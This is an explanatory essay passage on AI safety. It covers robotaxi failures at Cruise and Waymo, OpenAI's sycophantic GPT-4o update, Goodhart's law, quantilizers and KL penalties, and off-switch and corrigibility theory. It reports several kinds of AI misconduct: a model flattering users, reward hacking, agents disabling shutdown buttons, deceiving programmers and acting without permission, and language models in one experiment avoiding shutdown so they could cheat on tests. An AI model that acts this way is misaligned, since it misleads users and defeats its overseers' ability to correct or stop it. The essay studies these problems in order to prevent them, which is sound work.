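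People outside the company can stop a fleet only if they know what has happened. Cruise's managers spent the first night rebutting reports that their car had caused the accident. By morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise's staff didn't mention it at the first meetings with state and federal regulators. They played a video, or tried to over poor internet connections, and waited for questions. Quinn Emanuel did not find that they had intended to mislead anyone, but Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The company kept the rest of its fleet on the road, and California did not suspend Cruise's driverless permit until 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

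### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

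Under the rule, however, a car could also request a person's confirmation before going ahead with its choice. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Videos showed several of them stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. Few cars wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

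The cars had correctly recognised the dark signals, and requesting confirmation from a person is reasonable at one unfamiliar junction. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early on, when it had fewer cars, and the step took no account of how many other cars would be sending requests at the same time. It works as long as difficult situations arise independently, but a power cut creates the same difficulty across a city at once.

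During the blackout Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Leaving less for the remote assistants to decide is probably the right choice at a dark signal, given how many the cars had already crossed, but it addresses the shortage of human attention by reducing human involvement.

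*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Koopman and another safety researcher, Missy Cummings, want operators to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman said in the article that an earthquake "would have been a problem". After the Cruise crash he advised waiting for a person, but in the power cut the waiting itself caused trouble. His advice still makes sense for ordinary collisions, which are rare and scattered enough for a small team to handle. But an earthquake could cause many collisions, knock out traffic signals and cut the phone network within the same minute.

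### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which lets researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own staff. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, took 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and compared them with human driving in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas, adjusted for place, hour and day of the week:

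| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate against the human benchmark | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82 per cent lower | 77 to 88 per cent lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86 per cent lower | 80 to 93 per cent lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90 per cent lower | 78 to 100 per cent lower |

The adjustment matters because robotaxis drive a lot late at night, when people are most likely to crash. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates are roughly three to six times the average. People who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the type of crash. Without the adjustment, Waymo's 82 per cent would fall to between 69 and 75 per cent, so most of the difference does not depend on it.

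More recent figures are similar. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts. That works out to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent through chance alone.

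The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps and human drivers often don't report real crashes. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (the interval runs from 60 to 75). Their rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on very few crashes.

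The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the rate of injury crashes for human drivers there at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The IIHS study used police reports for the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. The comparison least favourable to Waymo is between its own count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark. Waymo's rate is still 47 per cent lower, even though its count includes minor injuries that police never hear about.

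Empty cars also distort the injury figures, since a car with nobody in it has fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no one on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes at all American operators with crashes reported to the police. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes, in 44 per cent of those where the car had occupants, and in 66 per cent of the human ones. Empty cars thus explained about 42 per cent of the gap. If the same correction applied to Scanlon and colleagues' result, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72 per cent instead of 82. (An empty car that spares its absent passenger is still a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.)

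Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a comparison over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

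Studies by different people using very different methods make it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Whether that is good enough depends on the risk budget. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". A sober, attentive driver would set a stricter standard, though nobody has a simple way to measure how often such a driver crashes.

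Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that deaths are still too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers. According to IIHS figures, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, but at 95 per cent confidence this rules out only rates more than about 2.7 times the human rate.

These results don't apply to other companies. American law doesn't require robotaxi operators to publish their mileage, and most release little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Good average results also don't explain what went wrong in a particular crash. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

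Crash rates are also a poor measure of how a fleet behaves when its fallback fails. They include the cars that stalled in December 2025 only if somebody hit them, and they leave out delays to an ambulance stuck behind one. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles before the October 2023 crash, the first in which one injured a pedestrian. The day before that crash, their record would have looked reassuring, even though the faulty pullover rule was already in the fleet's software.

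Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events. This is reasonable for human drivers, who mostly make mistakes one at a time, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. Companies also keep changing that software, so a record of 127 million miles covers many versions and includes no driving by the next one.

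## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and limits on optimisation

OpenAI also changes its software often. In the year after May 2024 it released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, to adjust the model's personality and make it more helpful. An update in late April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

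### Training on approval

In the last stage of training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and is liked by users. Engineers usually test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one update.

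The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as an example with invented numbers shows. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores higher overall as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.25, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone (0.75 to 0.675), but the flattering answer scores higher after both (0.75 to 0.70).

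### Why the tests looked good

The new model's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model, and these users seemed to like the new one.

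The trial with users was a poor check for this fault because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win. If users liked flattery, a flattering model would score higher in both training and the trial, so the trial could miss a fault that training had rewarded. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the model deserved it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable quantitative results, and it launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

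The decision to launch was less foolish than it looks now, because a company that held back every update some tester found a little odd would release very few. But when careful readers' judgements conflict with user ratings, it is worth finding out why before launching to 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try an early version.

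### Rolling back

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff watching the model in use could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

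Two feedback loops shaped the model's behaviour. In the first, training adjusted the model according to users' ratings. Users approved of flattery, so training produced more of it. In the second, staff monitored the results and corrected them, but only after about three days. If the update led one in 100,000 weekly users to make a serious mistake in that time, 5,000 people would have made one.

Rollback worked because OpenAI had kept the earlier version, knew how it behaved and controlled which version its users received. If people had been able to download the model, OpenAI could not have recalled their copies. Rollback also could not reverse the consequences for anyone who had quit a job or stopped taking a medicine with the withdrawn version's encouragement.

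An analogy with spaceflight suggests that developers should expect to need such corrections indefinitely. A rocket launched towards Mars at exactly the right angle and then left alone would miss by millions of kilometres because of turbulence and small variations in thrust. Spacecraft get there by measuring their course and correcting it on the way. Similarly, each round of retraining may shift a model's values a little, so measuring and correcting the drift after every round is more promising than trying to instil perfect values at the start.

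Feedback also works with only a rough theory of the system. A thermostat works even though it is far simpler than the movement of air in a room. Developers have an advantage over spacecraft engineers because they can pause between rounds until their measurements are finished.

The GPT-4o update supports this argument, but it also shows how much depends on the measurements. Engineers can describe a spacecraft's course with a few numbers and agree on where it should go, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model's character can drift. A correction must also be in the right direction, and thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o's behaviour worse. Unlike a spacecraft, a model can also learn to score well on the measurements without behaving well.

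### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in British monetary policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) presents Goodhart's law as the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

It helps to think of a proxy score as true value plus an error. Choosing the highest score favours answers that are really good, but it also favours answers with large errors. The harder the search, the more the errors can matter. Imagine a model whose answers vary in true value along a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An automatic scorer measures their value perfectly, except that one answer in 10,000 contains a pattern that confuses it. These answers are worth 0, but the scorer gives them 100. The model writes a batch of answers, and the one with the highest score wins:

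| Answers in the batch | Chance that the winner is a faulty answer | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 per cent | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 0.0 |

A tester who tried batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 would see the true value rise each time and might reasonably try larger ones. But a batch of 100,000 would lose the entire gain.

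The law also applies to OpenAI's remedies. If engineers start training models to score well on a sycophancy test, it will stop being useful as a test, and they will need another one that wasn't used in training.

### Choosing from the top one per cent

If searching too hard causes the trouble, a designer can build an agent that limits its search. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, proposed such an agent in 2015, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

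A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of actions, such as those a competent person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q and draws one at random, favouring actions that are more likely under the base distribution. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions the base distribution could produce.

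The advantage of this rule is a limit on harm that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The base picks from the top fraction only q of the time, whereas the quantilizer always does, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this, including for an action that straddles the cut-off. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

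expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base ÷ q

If the base has an expected cost of 0.001 per decision and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if, for example, the base takes an action with a cost of 1 once in every 1,000 decisions and all of these actions rank in the top 1 per cent. They then make up a tenth of that group, so the quantilizer chooses one of them a tenth of the time.

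This works without knowing which actions are harmful, as long as we know how much harm the base causes on average. With the faulty scorer above, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose a faulty answer 1 per cent of the time, and its choices would have an average true value of about 2.6. These figures stay the same however many answers it ranks. Picking the single best of n answers, by contrast, can make any answer up to n times likelier, so the danger grows with n.

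An agent that only seeks a good enough score might get it by building an optimiser. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if such actions are very rare in its base distribution. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same kind of limit on harm.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers of language models already limit optimisation in a different way. Many of them subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

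KL = sum over all answers of P(a) × log(P(a)/D(a))

Here D(a) is the starting model's probability of giving answer a, P(a) is the trained model's, and log is the natural logarithm. KL measures how much more likely the trained model's answers have become on average, on a logarithmic scale. Training maximises the average score minus β times KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, gives the optimal solution, in which P(a) is proportional to D(a) × exp(score/β). If β is 1 and one answer scores 10 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 22,000. A larger score difference would increase this factor, since KL has no fixed cap like 1/q.

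Experiments have shown that moving further from the starting point helps at first and then hurts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, gives a formula due to Gao and colleagues:

true reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂ × KL

If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, for example, the true reward peaks at 2.5 above its starting value at a KL of 25 and returns to that starting value at a KL of 100. Methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data.

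Because KL is an average, it can stay small while one rare answer becomes much more common. Suppose the starting model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times, and training raises that to once in a hundred while leaving the relative proportions of all other answers unchanged. The disastrous answer is now ten million times as likely, yet KL is only about 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach a KL of 4.6, about thirty times as much, without making any answer more than a hundred times as likely.

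Kwa and colleagues worked out when this weakness matters. A heavy-tailed error is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If an answer's score is too high by t points, giving that answer a fraction c/t of the time raises the average score by about c. As t grows, a heavy-tailed distribution makes the KL cost of this shrink towards zero. A model can therefore reach any average score, however high, with almost no penalty and no improvement in true value. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, a weaker penalty leads to better answers. (The proof also requires true value to be light-tailed and without an upper limit.)

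Tests on two fairly small reward models were mostly reassuring. Scores for ordinary text looked light-tailed. An automated search found text that scored 2.24, compared with a normal average of 0.33, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it. Writing it 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 from the starting model. But Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice aren't independent of quality, and that later reward models may have heavier tails.

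### Newer penalties

Some researchers have looked for replacements for the KL limit. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) rewarded models for keeping their answers varied but didn't penalise them for moving away from their starting point. Rewarding variety alone doesn't keep a model near behaviour that people have checked. The models in the study often over-optimised and became unstable, whereas training with a KL limit remained stable.

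In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use Rényi divergences, which give extra weight to answers that have become much more likely. At the extreme, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability has increased, and a quantilizer caps that factor. They prove that this penalty can keep the reward finite under heavy-tailed errors where KL fails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, stronger versions of the penalty reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the true reward.

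Another approach is to steer training towards answers whose scores are more reliable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to an answer lowers the score, so they penalise steep slopes during training. This did better than a KL penalty in their tests, and it stopped a small model from fooling the language model that graded its maths. They don't show that it would keep a model away from a broad plateau, where many similar wrong answers all score highly.

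Flattery may well be such a plateau, since there are many ways to praise someone and most of them please. The other limits probably wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o either. A thumbs-up is a bounded reward, so it has no heavy tail, and people flatter each other often enough that a model can flatter more without moving far from its starting point. If 5 per cent of replies in the base distribution are flattering, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could flatter every time without exceeding its bound. Limits on optimisation are much better suited to rare failures that only a hard search would find.

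### Costs and gaps

The quantilizer's bound depends on the expected cost of its base distribution. If that cost is 0.05 rather than 0.001, the bound for q = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 5. People may also behave safely in familiar situations and badly in new ones, so an estimate of the cost made in one setting may not hold in another.

Hidden benefits can offset hidden damage in the base's average, but a quantilizer may keep the damage and lose the benefits. Suppose that once in every 1,000 decisions the base does hidden damage worth 1,000, and equally often does hidden good worth 1,000. Its average net damage is zero. If only the damaging action ranks in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer that samples from that 1 per cent will take it one time in ten, doing average damage of 100 per decision. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.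 If losses have a limit but gains don't, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward when its real task was to hop along. An agent trained to optimise the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer did much better in the hopping game but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory provided a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of recordings, so they only approximated the rule in the proof.

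Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. A bound of 0.1 per decision adds up to 10 over a hundred decisions. The guarantee is weaker still against harm that requires several steps. If the base would take each step of a five-step plan one time in a hundred, it completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. But a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with q = 0.01 will complete the plan every time if each step ranks in the top 1 per cent when its turn comes.

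Choosing among whole plans would keep the probability below one in 100 million, but ranking whole plans is much harder than ranking single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm that works if the hidden harms of different steps are independent. Long plans often break that assumption, because an early step that is harmless by itself can make a later one dangerous.

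Limits on optimisation also make systems less capable. If the base would find a proof of a theorem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million. Few developers would accept that limit for mathematics, where they also have less reason to impose it because a proof checker is a far better measure than a thumbs-up. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Even these rewards can mislead, for instance when a model concentrates on the required answer format instead of the mathematics.

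For softer goals, developers may be tempted to loosen the limit gradually. A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* warns that a little more optimisation will always look attractive because each step adds little damage. If quality follows a bell curve, reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average choice from about 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but also multiplies the bound on harm by ten. Developers would see the improvement in the next product test but might not notice the extra risk for years.

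Quantilizers are also hard to build when q is very small. Someone can build one with q = 0.01 by sampling a few thousand answers and picking at random from the best 1 per cent, but this method needs far too many samples when q is one in a billion. Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

### Where to stop

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because its capacity, data and training are limited, and the objective itself is only a proxy for what the developers want. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends largely on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true value. If they are, further optimisation can become useless or harmful.

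Because the true goal can't be written down, nobody can find in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues consider such harm a plausible default. They add that capable agents may come to resist correction, because correction would lower their scores. They therefore propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting how capable a model can become.

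The premises about imperfect training and imperfect goals are sound, but the step from them to a harmful default is weaker. It relies on results for particular families of probability distributions and on a judgement that errors in general-purpose systems will have the heavier tails. If those tails are unknowable, as the paper also claims, nobody can be confident that they are heavy.

The proposed remedy has a similar difficulty. Engineers can't leave a margin before a breaking point whose position they don't know. With the faulty scorer, stopping at 1,000 answers would have been about right and stopping at 100,000 disastrous, but engineers couldn't have known that beforehand. A quantilizer's limit can be set without finding the breaking point. The minimum q is the base's expected harm divided by the harm the owner is willing to accept, so if these are 0.001 and 0.1, q must be at least 0.01.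 This limit is principled, but it requires a trustworthy base and a good estimate of its expected harm, and neither exists for most of what general-purpose models do.

A cap on capability wouldn't have prevented the sycophantic update, since much weaker models can flatter people. OpenAI also didn't need to know in advance how far it could optimise before the model's behaviour got worse, because it could notice the problem afterwards and roll back the update. Maier and colleagues' argument for limiting optimisation is much stronger for systems that could interfere with a rollback or do lasting damage before anyone notices. It makes sense to stop optimising those systems well short of the highest score, even without knowing exactly how much is being given up.

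## The off-switch game and designs that accept shutdown

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o by changing which version its servers ran, and the model could not prevent this. An agent with access to its own servers might be able to, and if it optimises a fixed goal, it will often have a reason to.

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot scores 10 points for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but it loses 1 point for being late. Leaving the switch alone scores 8 on average, and disabling it scores 9. A robot that picks the higher score will disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

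*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent also doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes any new agents it builds corrigible too. A stop button is enough for simple machines. Corrigibility becomes a problem when an agent can consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it or building a copy without one.

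Theorists disagree about how many agents would have a reason to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain mathematical models, the best policy for most goals tends to avoid it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most goals reveals little about how an agent with a particular goal will behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that avoiding shutdown may serve one of them but damage the others.

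Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which treats every goal that fits an agent's training as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at best an even chance of not stealing an albino one. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that every capable agent will resist shutdown. They are less reassuring to a designer, who needs to know whether one particular agent with an incompletely specified goal will resist.

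### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the goal to maximising value for a person when the robot is uncertain what that person values. The robot considers an action worth U to the person, who knows U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

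Write E for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting is worth E[U]. If the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

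For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting gives 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off gives 0. Deferring gives 6, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. The robot gains from deferring because the person's decision carries information about U. If the switch were instead pressed at random half the time, waiting would give −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

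But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, deferring has an expected value of 6(1 − p) − 8p, or 6 − 14p. This is negative when p is above 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that point the robot stops deferring and switches itself off, which is at least harmless.

A more confident robot fails less harmlessly. Here are the same two values of U with different probabilities:

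| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14p | 43 per cent | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11p | 18 per cent | Acts without permission |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1p | 2 per cent | Acts without permission |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01p | 0.2 per cent | Acts without permission |

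As a robot learns what people want, it moves down this table and tolerates less human error. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

Their own model of human error is kinder than mine of a fixed p, since it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the incentive to defer is

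σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks along with the robot's uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, where a robot facing a fallible person keeps its switch only if it is uncertain.

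### When the robot is wrong about its own uncertainty

A robot that is confident but mistaken is dangerous because it may bypass the off switch, which is meant to prevent such mistakes. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and shutdown 0. The robot estimates a 0.99 probability that its action is good, when the true probability is 0.6, and the person deciding whether to allow it errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts without permission and gets −2 on average, when deferring would have given 5.3.

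As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Ryan Carey found that this problem can arise inside the framework meant to prevent it, because an agent that starts with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality can remain incorrigible. Soares and colleagues had already described a case in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the programmers' mistaken definition of the goal.

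Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because it does less good when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents.

The robot may also have other ways to learn whether an action is good. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring in the original example has an expected value of 4.6. If the robot could disable the switch and run its own test with an error rate of 5 per cent, it would get 5.3, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The game also assumes that asking has no drawback, such as delay. When the probability that the action is good is 0.99, asking even a person who never errs adds only 0.2 to the value of acting, so a short wait could outweigh the benefit.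 Waymo's cars waited in the power cut because their rules required it, but a robot that weighed the delay against the benefit of asking might have driven on.

### Private information

So far the person has known everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side something the other can't see. In their example, a person wants an assistant to run some code that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

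| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without giving the person a chance to stop it, even though the person is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

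Telling the person which kind of code it is would solve this, since they could then choose correctly every time and average 2. In general, either side can safely make the decision if it knows everything relevant that the other knows. Smaller changes in what each side knows have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the best policy defer *less* often. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect.

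More information never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, so an assistant that asks less may be an improvement when judged by payoff. But an onlooker can't easily tell whether an assistant bypasses people because it knows about the code or because its goal is wrong. I consider that a serious drawback for keeping people in control, and the payoffs don't include it.

### Making shutdown worth exactly as much

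A different approach makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An ordinary optimiser would try to gain control of the detonator or the person, but an agent indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

Soares and colleagues showed why the payoff for shutting down has to be exactly right. Suppose an agent gets 10 for finishing its task if nobody presses the button, and c for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can hide its faults, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action reduces the payoff for finishing the task from 10 to 9.

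| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide faults | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps running. If its payoff for being shut down is 0, it deceives its programmers to stop them from pressing the shutdown button. If that payoff is 20, it alarms them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing real harm. At 10 it does neither. Utility indifference tries to remove both incentives by adjusting the shutdown payoff to match what the agent would have expected without the shutdown.

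An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press of its shutdown button also gains nothing by keeping the button working. If it could raise its payoff from 10 to 10.1 by using the button's wiring to mend a machine, it would take the wiring. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements, which include that an agent pass its shutdown behaviour on to any new agents it creates.

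Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built agents with a safety layer and an incentive to protect its key parts. Proofs and simulations support the design in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but strong enough hostile forces could break it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes another repair, which changes the agent's goal so that it plans as though it could reject any shutdown request without losing anything. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing a request, and it accepts one when it arrives. This worked in two small simulated worlds where standard methods failed. In a third experiment, language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, and giving them the transformed goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown so that they could cheat. The models got this goal from a prompt, so the experiment showed that they could follow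 a description of it but did not test whether training would reliably instil it.

### Learning from interruptions

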